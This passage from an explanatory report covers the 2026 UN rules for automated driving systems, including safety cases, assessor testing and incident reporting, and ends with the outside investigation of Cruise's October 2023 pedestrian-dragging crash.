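A manufacturer that changes its system to fix a significant new safety problem must also report the change and describe any scenario it had not anticipated. This is the closest the rules come to turning real incidents into shared tests, but the report goes to authorities, and the regulation does not require anyone to add the scenario to a library that other developers can use.

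### The UN rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for self-driving systems in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two texts with largely the same technical content but different legal effects, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides separately whether to put it into law.

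Regulation No. 185 and the global template both require a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, which sets out its claims, the arguments for them and the evidence. The approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, but the global template lets a country designate another assessor.

The UN rules have fewer fixed tests than the EU regulation. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a technology that differs widely between companies, since a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But it also makes the result depend more on the assessor's skill and on evidence that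 outsiders can't see.

Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. The European Commission proposed an explanation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, under which they would choose scenarios based on the system's description, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. They could also test at the edge of that domain or outside it, which would help them find weaknesses just beyond the range of the manufacturer's own scenarios.

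The draft was less clear on whether an assessor could demand evidence on scenarios the manufacturer had left out. In April 2026, SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed wording that would let an authority name missing scenarios and request further test evidence on them, under protocols agreed with the manufacturer (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026)). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may also require demonstrations, audits or more tests.

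A UN working group continued work on the details at a meeting in Sydney in October 2026. The United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no matching assessment instructions. Japan asked for a discussion of end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to trace after a crash. That difficulty would also affect any attempt to test prediction separately.

Later that month the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI models, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would greatly reduce testing, but an audit of procedures can miss a fault in a particular release, such as the one Cruise introduced in January 2023.

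The United States has no federal safety rule for self-driving systems. NHTSA is collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027, and possible topics include safety cases and testing methods. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the UN rules as the beginning of a framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

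### An outside investigation of Cruise

Outsiders sometimes get access to an operator's closed evidence without an approval process. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. An outside law firm, Quinn Emanuel, examined internal messages and interviewed employees to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical cause.

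In a report that Cruise published in January 2024, Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. An outsider without the car's internal data could have seen the movement on video but not the reason for it.

The investigation covered one crash and the company's response to it. Exponent did not assess how accurate Cruise's forecasts were across the fleet, whether its test scenarios covered its operational design domain, or how often its cars crashed. An audit of those questions would need access to the fleet's logs, test results and mileage.
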